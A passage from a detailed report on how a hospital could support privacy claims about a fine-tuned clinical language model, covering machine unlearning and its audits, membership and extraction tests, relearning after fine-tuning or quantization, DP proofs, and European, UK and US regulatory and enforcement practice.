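Certified unlearning requires them to be provably close. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, give a definition that borrows ε and δ from differential privacy. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $\bar{A}$ a reference procedure that uses only the retained notes. For every possible forget set and every set $S$ of models,

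$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\bar{A}(D_r) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped.

Certified unlearning covers the removal of a whole group at once, while a DP guarantee covers one patient at a time. If the hospital had trained with patient-level DP at ε = 1.8, each of the 20 patients would have that protection without any unlearning. For all 20 together, the standard bound multiplies ε by 20, giving 36, and increases δ so much that the guarantee rules out nothing. The hospital therefore could not present its DP guarantee as certified unlearning of the group.

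Most certified methods also require a convex loss, which language models do not have. A convex loss roughly forms a single bowl, which makes it possible to calculate how far removing a record moves the lowest point. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe two newer methods that avoid this requirement. Model clipping keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero, adds noise for a prescribed number of steps and then fine-tunes on the retained data. Rewind-to-delete adds noise at the end, but its proof covers only training in which every step uses the entire dataset. Hospitals fine-tune in small batches, so that certificate would not apply to the example model.

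*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as an update to the model together with a certificate for that update. It argues that test results alone are not a sufficient certificate where privacy is at stake. Most unlearning methods used on language models have only test results to support them.

### Stronger tests of unlearned models

Those results often look good because the tests are weak. Hayes and colleagues compared a common membership test, which treats every record alike, with a stronger likelihood-ratio attack adapted to unlearning. The stronger attack compares models that learned and then unlearned a record with models that never saw it. On image classifiers trained with the two best unlearning methods, the common test was right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stronger attack's advantage over guessing was two to three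 times as large.

They then fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 examples of their own. These were 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts, such as a named person's salary, and 100 false or adversarial answers. After 15 epochs the model had memorised all 300. They tried to remove one group at a time, either by training further on the retained data or by lowering the probability of the unwanted examples. For the private facts and the false answers, the accuracy of the stronger attack never fell below 80%.

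The random strings illustrate the stopping problem. Further training on the retained data hid them best after two epochs, but by the tenth the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues also tried to stop unlearning each string once its probability had fallen to the level expected from a model that had never seen it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling because unlearning the other strings also lowered them, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

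A hospital's model would probably memorise less than one trained for 15 epochs on 1,300 examples, so these percentages may overstate its risk. The attack also detects any difference from a retrained model, including one caused by unlearning too much. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes removing a record's influence from hiding that the record was ever there. A model might no longer reveal a patient's diagnosis but still reveal that the patient had asked to be removed.

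Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a similar attack to get a lower bound on ε, much as canary tests do for differential privacy. They repeatedly trained small models, unlearned some of the data from each, and tried to identify which data had been unlearned. The table gives the lower bounds for randomly chosen data removed from an image model and for roles removed from a model of Shakespeare's plays.

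| Method | Formal guarantee in this setting | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on retained data only | None | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Pushing down the forget set, then further training | None | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | Only if the loss is convex, which it was not | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Model clipping | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |

An ε above 10 permits almost any leak, so most of these figures are clear failures. The Hessian-based update is the most useful warning for anyone reading a certificate. Its guarantee was proved for convex losses and does not hold for neural networks, but a vendor could truthfully quote the proof while applying the method to one. On the images, the method scored worse than those with no guarantee.

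The low figures are harder to interpret. The same method scored 0.17 on Shakespeare and 79.5 on images, so success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on another. The audit of model clipping also found an ε of about zero when the researchers had set the guarantee as loosely as ε = 100,000, which limits nothing. The guarantee therefore cannot have produced the low score, and the audit may have been too weak to find what was left.

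### Unlearning patients in clinical models

Davoudi and colleagues ran the test most relevant to the hospital. They trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published case reports, along with six questions and answers about each patient. They held out two more questions per patient to check whether unlearning had removed the information or only the answers the model was trained on. They then tried four methods of unlearning the information about between 5% and 25% of the patients.

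When the patients were chosen at random, two of the methods, RMU and SimNPO, barely worked, with forgetting scores below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third, KL-Min, scored above 0.9, but only because the model had broken down and often repeated the same token. GradDiff appeared to do better when removing up to 15% of patients, but the model broke down in the same way at 20%. Even at 5%, its answers about the removed patients contained 14.3% of the disease terms from their notes and answers on factual questions, the same share as with RMU and SimNPO.

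After unlearning with RMU or SimNPO, the models could answer the new questions about as well as before. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning had affected answers to particular questions but left the information in the notes accessible. They warn that relying on any of the four methods to fulfil an erasure request would create a false sense of compliance.

A weakness of their scores is that they compare each model with the same model before unlearning, not with one retrained without the removed patients. A retrained model would also use the word "metastasis" when asked about someone's cancer, so part of that 14.3% is ordinary medical vocabulary. The smallest group they removed was 441 patients, and unlearning 20 could be easier or harder. Hayes and colleagues note that some methods do much worse on small forget sets.

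A vendor might prefer to cite *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning* (Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues, 2026). Its method changed 0.19% of a clinical model's parameters and reduced the model's F1 score on the targeted class to 0.0004, while the average score on the other classes remained 0.48. But the method makes a model stop predicting a whole class, which is a different task from removing one patient's records. A classifier can stop assigning a diagnosis code while its deeper layers, which this method doesn't change, still hold details of patients with that diagnosis. *REMEDI* also tested existing unlearning methods on clinical records and found a trade-off between forgetting and usefulness.

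### Removed content that returns

A partner that fine-tunes an unlearned model may accidentally undo the unlearning, even if the model passed every test when the hospital shared it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data. A model retrained without the records should not do this, since it has nothing to recover. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier experiments restored forgotten content with only small amounts of loosely related data, which suggests that current unlearning methods suppress a model's outputs and leave the underlying information in place.

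The example partner might well fine-tune the model on its own patients' notes, which is an ordinary reason to want the weights. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that recovery of unlearned facts grows with further training, so evaluators look for the point during that training when recovery is highest. A single check at the end, or after a few steps, could miss that point.

Compressing the model carries a similar risk. Organisations often store weights at lower precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten knowledge when stored with 4 bits per weight, while 8-bit versions behaved much like the uncompressed unlearned models. Four bits allow only 16 values, compared with 256 for eight bits. If unlearning has changed a weight only slightly, rounding can erase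 the change.

The hospital could make both changes itself and test the model again. To tell whether a correct answer was a recovered memory or a good guess, it would need to make the same changes to a model retrained without the records and compare the two. But a hospital that has a retrained model can share that one instead. Approximate unlearning may be the only affordable choice for companies with enormous pretrained models, but it is much harder to justify for a model that takes 160 GPU hours to fine-tune.

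### Why the weights cannot prove unlearning

Suppose the hospital sends the partner a new set of weights and says it retrained without the 20 patients. The partner cannot confirm this by examining the weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different datasets can produce the same model. Each training step depends on an average over a batch, and different batches can have the same average, just as 3 and 5 have the same average as 2 and 6. A dishonest hospital could therefore leave the model unchanged and claim it was trained without the withdrawn patients. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that the model's owner ran a particular unlearning algorithm, designed to allow outside scrutiny.

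Testing the weights can refute a claim of unlearning but cannot establish one. If the model completes a withdrawn patient's name with their telephone number, the hospital's real notes on the other 49,980 patients almost certainly would not have produced those weights, though some contrived set of other notes might have. A model that passes might have been trained either with or without the withdrawn patients' notes.

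Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest vendor can game tests that use planted records. In these tests, a patient or auditor adds marked records to the training data, asks the vendor to delete them and checks whether the model still responds to the marks. It is safer for an outside auditor to observe the retraining, or to repeat it from a fixed list of notes, a recorded starting model and the saved code. Exact unlearning suits this kind of check because it is ordinary fine-tuning with a shorter list of patients.

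### Effects on the patients who remain

Removing some patients' records can make others easier to attack. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the records most vulnerable to a privacy attack and found that other records, previously safe, became vulnerable to the same attack. This happens because a record's exposure depends on the other records in the training data. If two patients share a rare disease and one withdraws, the other's notes may become the only ones about that disease, and so easier to attack.

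This matters most when the hospital removes patients because an audit found them exposed. Suppose a membership audit identifies 50 highly vulnerable patients, and the hospital retrains without them. The hospital cannot report that it has removed all the exposed patients, because the audit applied to a different training set. It would have to audit the remaining 49,950 again and might find more who are exposed. Carlini and colleagues doubt that defences of this kind will work without training that has rigorous privacy guarantees.

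Twenty patients who withdraw for their own reasons are less likely to include many of the most unusual records, so the effect should usually be smaller. But many approximate methods train further on the retained data, which could reduce privacy for patients who never asked to have their records removed. In the image experiments by Hayes and colleagues, a method closely related to GradDiff made the membership attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained examples they measured.

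Unlearning can also reduce accuracy more for some patients than for others. As Davoudi and colleagues removed more cancer patients, up to a quarter of the whole dataset, two methods lowered the usefulness score for the remaining cancer patients from about 0.83 to 0.37, while the score for patients with other diseases stayed above 0.9. Twenty withdrawals from 50,000 would rarely do comparable damage, but 20 from a small rare-disease clinic might. Retraining without the withdrawn records would also lose some of what the model had learned from them. The study had no retrained model for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the loss was unavoidable and how much the methods caused.

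### What the hospital could say about the 20 patients

The two approaches support very different statements:

| | Full retraining on 49,980 patients | Approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 who withdrew | Their charts were not in this model's training data | Named tests no longer detected their records in this version |
| What supports the claim | The list of notes, the starting model, the code and the training logs | Test results, which a better attack could overturn |
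| If the partner fine-tunes or compresses the model | The claim still holds | The hospital needs new tests |
| The other 49,980 | No new assurance, and earlier audits need repeating | No new assurance, and some patients may be more exposed |

Retraining gives the 20 patients nearly the strongest position available under the EDPB's draft No Inference test, because the retrained model is the comparison model $A(D')$ for them. The hospital would also have to remove mentions of the 20 from relatives' charts. If it chose its training settings by trying them on all 50,000 patients, those settings could still reflect a little information about the 20, although this is very unlikely to reveal a diagnosis.

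The hospital cannot have the same confidence about the remaining patients, because their notes are still in the training data and an audit of the old weights does not cover the new weights.

Testing an approximate unlearning method could take the hospital more compute than the method saves. The language-model experiment by Hayes and colleagues used 20 models trained with the examples to be removed and 20 trained without them. At 160 GPU hours each, 40 such models would take the hospital 6,400 GPU hours, 40 times the compute needed to retrain once. A weaker test would use less compute, but weaker tests have repeatedly made failed unlearning look successful.

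Neither approach changes copies of the model that the partner already has, so the hospital has to rely on the partner to delete them. Sending a replacement can also create a new leak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that use the difference between a model's old and new versions to infer or reconstruct the deleted records. Approximate unlearning probably makes these attacks easier, because the two versions differ only by the changes aimed at the patients who withdrew. The hospital should get confirmation that the partner has deleted the old version before sending the new one.

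### Orders to delete models

US authorities have sometimes required companies to destroy models built on wrongly obtained data. In the best-known health case, announced in March 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected personal information from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. The settlement required the companies to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

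The settlement discussed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) required the company to delete models as part of the remedy for collecting the data unlawfully. The article points out that the use of models was not the alleged wrong. A company could therefore face such an order even if its model had never leaked anything.

The FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. In 2021 it ordered the photo app company Everalbum to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data within 90 days. The law firm Mintz reports that the company confirmed the deletion in January 2022, and lists later orders against the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite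 Aid. The FTC order proposed for Rite Aid in 2023 covered facial recognition images and any algorithms developed from them, and required the company to direct third parties to delete them too. A similar order against the example hospital would also cover the partner's copy.

All of these orders required deletion, and none allowed unlearning instead. On a plain reading, the Everalbum wording would still cover a model adjusted to forget the data, because the company had developed it partly with that data. The company would have a much stronger argument that the order didn't cover a new model retrained from a clean starting point without the data.

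The FTC may now be less inclined to use this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remain available. On the same day, 30 March 2026, the agency released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, that required no deletion. The FTC had alleged that OkCupid gave a third party nearly three million users' photos without restricting their use.

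The recipient, a facial recognition company called Clarifai, deleted the photos anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company certified this to the FTC on 7 April and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai said it had not shared the data with anyone else, but it is not known whether models derived from the photos survive elsewhere.

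## Whether regulators could rely on the evidence

European data protection authorities have described the evidence they would weigh if a hospital claimed that its fine-tuned model was anonymous. US health regulators have published nothing as specific. In both places, the hospital has to assemble the evidence itself, and a regulator may review it only after a complaint or a breach.

### What European authorities would examine

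The EDPB groups the evidence in Opinion 28/2024 under design, analysis, testing and documentation, and accepts other approaches that protect people equally well.

Design covers the choice of training data, the removal of personal details before training, the training method, and any limits on the model's outputs. The board gives particular weight to effective privacy-preserving techniques such as DP. Output filters would add little to the example hospital's case, because the partner will have the weights.

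Analysis means checking that the developer built what it planned, for instance through code reviews and internal or external audits. A reviewer who reads the training code could catch faults that undermine DP, such as clipping a batch's average gradient instead of each patient's.

The board says that authorities should consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the attacks that the developer tried. It adds that successful testing against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". An authority that follows the opinion would therefore treat a clean extraction audit as evidence only about the attacks that were tried.

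The documentation should record who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, the assumed attackers, and what the hospital told the partner about remaining risks. It may also include the ratio of training data to model parameters. The example hospital has about 1.6 billion tokens of training data, which is 0.2 tokens per parameter if it adjusts all 8 billion weights, or about 33 if it trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter with 48 million parameters. The ratio is weak evidence by itself, because even the adapter, whose ratio looks much safer, has room for a telephone number for every patient.

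The EDPB says that if an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the hospital took effective measures, the authority may conclude that the hospital has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. A hospital with poor records could therefore be in violation even if its model leaks nothing.

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, sets out a method for applying the opinion. The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data. These include names and exact dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of training data, training without DP, and fine-tuning on personal data. The example hospital's model would show most of these signs. Their absence would not prove that a model is safe, and the CNIL expects attack tests in most cases.

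The CNIL advises starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a model on pseudonymised consultation reports and finds that simple prompts extract personal data from the public pre-training text. The hospital can then stop testing and assume that its patients' reports are just as easy to extract, or it can run harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately. Stopping early is sensible if the hospital is willing to treat its model as personal data, because the evidence from harder attacks is mainly useful for claiming that a model is anonymous.

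A hospital could also keep the weights and let the partner use the model through a secure system. The CNIL accepts that the GDPR may not apply to the use of such a system, even when it applies to the model inside, provided that attacks on the system fail and no user can reach or reconstruct the model. It recommends giving users enough documentation to verify this.

### Tools and codes in preparation

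The CNIL is also helping to build software for these tests. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise centre PEReN, and the privacy research project IPoP. It said companies rarely run privacy attacks because the research is scattered, the published code needs a lot of work before it can be used in production, and there is no common framework for coding the tests.

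CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the software, indicates what a standard audit might require. Applicants had to say whether the software could load their model directly, query it over an internal connection or work from stored predictions. They could also say whether they were able to supply "shadow models", the reference models that strong membership tests need. A shared library would save a hospital most of the programming, but the hospital would still have to train the shadow models. The partners planned to publish the library in autumn 2026 but apparently had not announced a release by early December.

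Like the EDPB, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, rejects the argument that models never store personal data. Its *Debunking data protection myths about AI* states that some models contain training data in a form that allows people to be identified. Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) reports the ICO's view that output filters "may not be sufficient" to carry out deletion requests, because the data stays in the model.

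The ICO has so far concentrated on large developers. Its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) describes seeking assurances from 11 of them about how they reduce harm. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers had changed their data practices by October. The ICO published expectations for developers of generative models at the same time. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, these broadly match the EDPB's but differ on documentation and on special category data, which includes health records. If a hospital has partners in both the UK and the EU, one file may not satisfy both regulators.

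Since 12 May 2026, the ICO has had a legal duty to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The firm expects the code in 2027. Courts would have to take it into account in relevant cases, and the ICO would have to consider it when enforcing the law. Nobody yet knows whether the code will describe acceptable tests for memorisation. If it does, an attestation based on those tests would carry more weight than one based on a vendor's own method.

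### HHS and the experts it relies on

HHS does not appear to have published a comparable list for AI models. Its de-identification guidance leaves the method to the expert but suggests considering how consistently a piece of information stays attached to a person, who else has access to it, and how well it distinguishes one person from another. A birth date ranks high on consistency, while a single blood glucose reading ranks low.

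These principles work well for a table of data, because the expert can see what the recipient will get. With a model, the expert has to run attacks to find out what it will reveal, so the determination can be no better than the attacks. There is also no settled professional method for the expert to follow. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* notes that neither HIPAA nor the GDPR prescribes a standard technical framework for evaluating synthetic health data from modern generative models, and that an audit cannot by itself establish that such data is legally anonymous.

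HHS does not approve expert determinations in advance, so the partner would rely on the expert's judgement without knowing whether HHS would agree. A cautious expert could use the EDPB's list as a template. The list has no legal force in the United States, but following it would produce the documentation of methods and results that HIPAA requires.

### What an outsider would have to see

The partner can repeat a canary test itself, but extraction audits and membership tests need the real notes, and giving the partner those notes would defeat the purpose of sharing only a model. The obvious solution is an independent auditor, bound by a confidentiality agreement and the relevant privacy law, who could work on the hospital's servers and send the partner only the conclusions.

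These audits can themselves use personal data. In its call for volunteers, the CNIL tells participants to identify a legal basis for the tests, run them in a secure environment, restrict and log access, and base no decision about any individual on the results. The results also need protection, because a patient-level membership audit ranks patients by how easy they are to attack, which would be very useful to an attacker.

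An auditor also needs to know that the hospital tested the same model it shared. The hospital can record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and the partner can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare. The hospital can also hash its training code and list of notes. Hashes reveal a later substitution, whether accidental or dishonest, but they do not show that the listed notes and code produced those weights.

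An auditor could check the hospital's account of the training by repeating it. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 160 GPU hours, which is affordable, although small differences in how processors round numbers can stop two runs from matching exactly. Differential privacy complicates this because its protection depends on random noise that stays secret. Anyone who has the seed that generated the noise could recreate the noise and subtract it. The hospital would have to trust the auditor with the seed and then destroy it. The auditor would need to know that the hospital had not tried many seeds and picked one that suited it.

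### Proving that DP training took place

Cryptography offers a way to avoid sharing either the notes or the seed. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A system called Confidential-DPproof, presented in 2024, applies this to DP training roughly as follows:

1. The hospital commits to its dataset by publishing a value that fixes the contents without revealing them.
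2. The hospital and the auditor generate the randomness together, so the hospital cannot choose convenient noise or batches.
3. The hospital trains the model and proves at each step that it selected the batch, clipped the gradients and added the noise as the method requires.
4. The auditor checks the proof and certifies the resulting ε and δ.

The system's developers took about 100 hours to certify an image classifier with 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55 and δ = 0.00001. A hospital could tolerate that delay, but the classifier was tiny compared with a language model that has billions of weights. These proofs take longer as the amount of calculation grows, so proving the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model this way does not look practical at present.

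Hardware-backed proof requires far less computation. Some recent processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, calculate a hash of its code, and sign a report containing that hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The hospital's training program could add hashes of the dataset and the finished weights to the report. The partner would then have evidence that specific code and data produced the model it received. The slowdown is usually modest, so this is feasible for a real language model.

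But the partner has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected Intel systems and forge reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine. An outside hacker is unlikely to have that access, but the party under suspicion may own the machine. The evidence is more convincing if the hospital trains the model at a cloud provider that has no stake in the result.

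Both methods can prove that the hospital ran a particular program, but not that the program calculates privacy correctly or that the hospital grouped the notes correctly by patient. A program with a faulty privacy calculation would still receive a valid signature. If one person has two record numbers after a hospital merger, the software will treat that person as two patients and provide a weaker guarantee than the certificate claims. Someone still has to read the code and inspect the data to find such errors.

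### When a claim proves unsupported

A false attestation can break consumer protection law as well as privacy law. The closest precedent is a Texas case about accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' charts for hospital staff, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement, alleging that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor substantiate them.

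Under the rule used earlier for extraction audits, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe error to support a severe-error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A vendor that advertised "fewer than one leak per 100,000 prompts" would likewise have to test about 300,000 randomly chosen prompts and find no leak. It would also have to specify the kind of prompts it meant, because a leak rate measured on doctors' ordinary questions does not show what an attacker could extract.

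The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive claims and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Its authority covers most vendors but generally not non-profit hospitals. In 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold record-keeping software to dentists, agreed to pay $250,000 over claims that its product encrypted patient data to industry standards. The FTC alleged that the product used a weaker method. A vendor that trains on shuffled batches and advertises "differential privacy" without a proof that covers such batches would be taking a similar risk, because the product may not provide that recognised protection.

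Absolute promises are also risky. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Monument, an online alcohol treatment service, had told users their information was "100% confidential" while disclosing it to advertising companies. A promise that a model "will not leak" is just as absolute, although Monument knew where it was sending the data and a hospital may not know what its model has memorised. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Vendors that test a model on one kind of data and advertise the result for another risk similar action.

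None of these cases concerned a claim about memorisation, so it is uncertain how a court would judge one. But they suggest that a hospital or vendor is safer making a narrow statement and explaining the method behind it. European regulators are moving in the same direction. In its draft anonymisation guidelines, the EDPB tells organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

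### The hospital's file

Suppose the hospital does nearly everything the earlier sections recommend. It trains with patient-level DP at ε = 1.8, plants invented patients, attacks the final weights with every real patient's notes, runs a patient-level membership audit, and retrains when 20 patients withdraw. The table shows what each kind of evidence could contribute and includes approximate unlearning for comparison.

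| Evidence | Strongest sentence it permits | Residual risk | What an outsider must see | Legal test it could help meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction audit of all patients | "On this date, these attacks recovered nothing about any patient from these weights" | Attacks and prior knowledge that the testers did not try | Real notes, prompts, outputs, weights | HIPAA expert determination; "insignificant" likelihood of extraction under the GDPR |
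| Patient-level membership test | "In 200 models trained this way, this attack scored no patient above 0.8" | Stronger attacks; differences between those models and the shared one | Scores for each patient, how the hospital grouped the notes, the training code | No Inference criterion, on membership |
| Canary test | "This test could not tell planted invented patients from unplanted ones" | Real patients who are more exposed than the canaries | Weights, list of canaries, proof of planting | None alone; supports the other evidence |
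| Patient-level DP at ε = 1.8 | "Apart from a negligible δ, no attack on this model can raise the odds that someone's chart was in the training data more than about sixfold" | Leaks within that limit; mentions in relatives' charts; faulty code | Code, noise level, batch selection, grouping of notes, other releases | HIPAA expert determination; "insignificant" likelihood under the GDPR |
| Full retraining | "We did not use these 20 patients' charts to train this model" | Mentions in other charts; old copies of the model | List of notes, starting model, code, logs | Erasure requests; No Inference criterion for those 20 |
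| Approximate unlearning | "These tests no longer detected the 20 patients' records" | Better attacks; recovery after fine-tuning or compression | Both versions, and a retrained model for comparison | Little on its own |

None of the evidence in the table supports the statement the partner asked for, that the model "will not leak patient records". Differential privacy comes closest because it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it limits the risk without eliminating it.

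The DP guarantee depends on correct code, and a canary test can expose code that is badly wrong. If the test found that ε was at least 3, the claimed ε of 1.8 would almost certainly be false. But a test that found nothing would not confirm the claim. It might miss errors such as shuffled batches, so the hospital also needs a code review.

DP and extraction tests cover different kinds of information. At ε = 1.8, an attacker who guesses a random six-digit record number has at most about six chances in a million of being right. The guarantee is much weaker for diagnoses. If eight diagnoses are equally likely, it allows the chance of a correct guess to rise from 12.5% to as much as 76%. If the attacker already knows that someone was a patient, their estimate of the chance that the person has HIV could rise from 1% to 27%, because the comparison is then between one chart and another in its place,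 which doubles ε. The real model may leak far less, but the hospital would need attack tests to support that claim.

Other combinations of evidence add less than they seem to because both methods can miss the same leaks. An extraction audit with greedy decoding and a membership test that reports only an average can both miss the same 50 exposed patients, so passing both is barely better than passing one. Similarly, neither note-level differential privacy nor canaries planted as single notes cover a detail that appears in all 12 of a patient's notes.

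Retraining can weaken the DP guarantee. When the hospital retrains without the 20 patients and sends the partner a new model, the other 49,980 patients have contributed to two releases. By simple addition, their ε rises from 1.8 to 3.6. More precise accounting would give a lower total, and the hospital could plan for retraining by adding more noise from the start. But it cannot quote ε = 1.8 for each model and let the partner assume that 1.8 is the overall limit.

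### When an attestation stops being valid

In its draft guidelines, the EDPB observes that re-identification usually becomes easier over time, as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. It also predicts that AI agents will cut the time and cost of running attacks and of gathering scattered public information. The board recommends building safety margins into the assessment and repeating it periodically. If the risk is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal data again.

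Different events affect different parts of the file:

| Event | Attack and canary tests | DP guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The partner fine-tunes or compresses the model | Need repeating on the new version | Still holds for the hospital's patients |
| The hospital releases another model trained on the same notes | Need repeating with both models available to the attacker | Weakens, because the values of ε add up |
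| Someone publishes a better attack | Need repeating with that attack | Still holds |
| The weights reach people outside the partner | Need repeating if those people may know more about the patients | Still holds |
| New outside data appears, such as a leaked patient list | Need repeating with that data | The limit on the change in odds holds, but suspicions may start higher |

The last row can matter even for a model with a valid guarantee. At ε = 1.8, a 1% suspicion that someone's chart was in the training data can rise to at most about 6%. If a leaked appointment list has already raised the suspicion to 30%, the model could raise it to 72%. The guarantee is the same in both cases, but an expert who judged the risk "very small" for an attacker without the list would have to reassess it.

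An attestation should identify the exact model weights by their hash and state the date, the recipient, the permitted uses and a review date. The contract should require the partner to report any further training or security breach, and to stop using the model and delete it if the hospital withdraws the attestation.

If somebody extracts patient data, the CNIL expects the provider to prevent further exploitation and, where possible, find out whether anyone has already exploited the weakness. The provider must also consider whether a data breach has occurred. A breach likely to put people at risk must be reported to the CNIL within 72 hours, and the patients must be told if the risk is high. Depending on how serious the incident is, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

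### Good tests or a proven bound

Under the CNIL's approach, a provider may escape liability for a successful attack if it did a sufficient, well-documented analysis, an unforeseeable advance later made extraction possible, and it responded properly. This supports the view that good tests can be enough. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR demands zero risk, and under both, the test is what someone could do by reasonable means. Regulators in other fields also rely on finite tests. For example, a medicine can reach the market after trials in a few thousand people, with monitoring afterwards to catch rare harms. On this view, an expert who has used strong attacks to try to extract every patient's records can reasonably call the risk of giving the model to a particular recipient very small.

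Defenders of proven bounds can reply that a hospital cannot recall leaked weights the way a regulator can withdraw a medicine. They can also point out that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned reassuring results from privacy tests, and that only a proof limits what a future attack could achieve. The GDPR's standard takes account of foreseeable technological developments, and after so many improvements in attacks, it is hard to call the next one unforeseeable.

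The hospital can resolve much of the disagreement by deciding what its attestation will claim. Good tests can support a judgement about the risk from a named recipient as of a given date, which is what a HIPAA expert gives. A promise that also covers attacks nobody has tried needs a proven bound on leakage, because tests cannot rule those attacks out. The bound must also be tight enough to give real protection. A differential privacy guarantee with ε = 8 is proven, but it permits almost any leakage of diagnoses, and a model with no proof and excellent test results may well be safer.

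### The lack of agreed thresholds

Even with perfect evidence, the regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency, for example, recommends a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09 for the clinical reports it publishes, which corresponds to placing each person in a group of at least 11 similar people. This limit applies to the chance of matching a record to a person, and it is hard to apply to a model because an attacker can start with the person's name and ask for the diagnosis.

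Researchers have not yet standardised the tests either. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* compares four prominent models that generate artificial patient records. Each has a published membership test, but the tests have little in common. One trains a classifier on the predictions of a reference model. Another uses the model's probabilities and the distance to generated records, and labels the closest half as members. A third ignores the order of medical events and applies a fixed distance threshold. The fourth compares records position by position. A regulator could not use these results to rank the four models or set a common pass mark.

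The nearest thing to an agreed standard is a 2025 framework for synthetic data that Pilgram and colleagues developed with a panel of experts. The panel agreed that evaluations should measure membership disclosure and attribute disclosure, and discouraged the common practice of judging privacy by how closely synthetic records resemble real ones. It also considered ε hard to interpret unless it was close to zero. The framework is only a partial precedent for the example hospital because it covers released data, and access to a model's weights allows attacks that aren't possible with its output alone. But it shows that specialists can agree on what to measure and which popular measures to drop. Regulators could adopt similar rules for fine-tuned models before anyone agrees on a numerical threshold.
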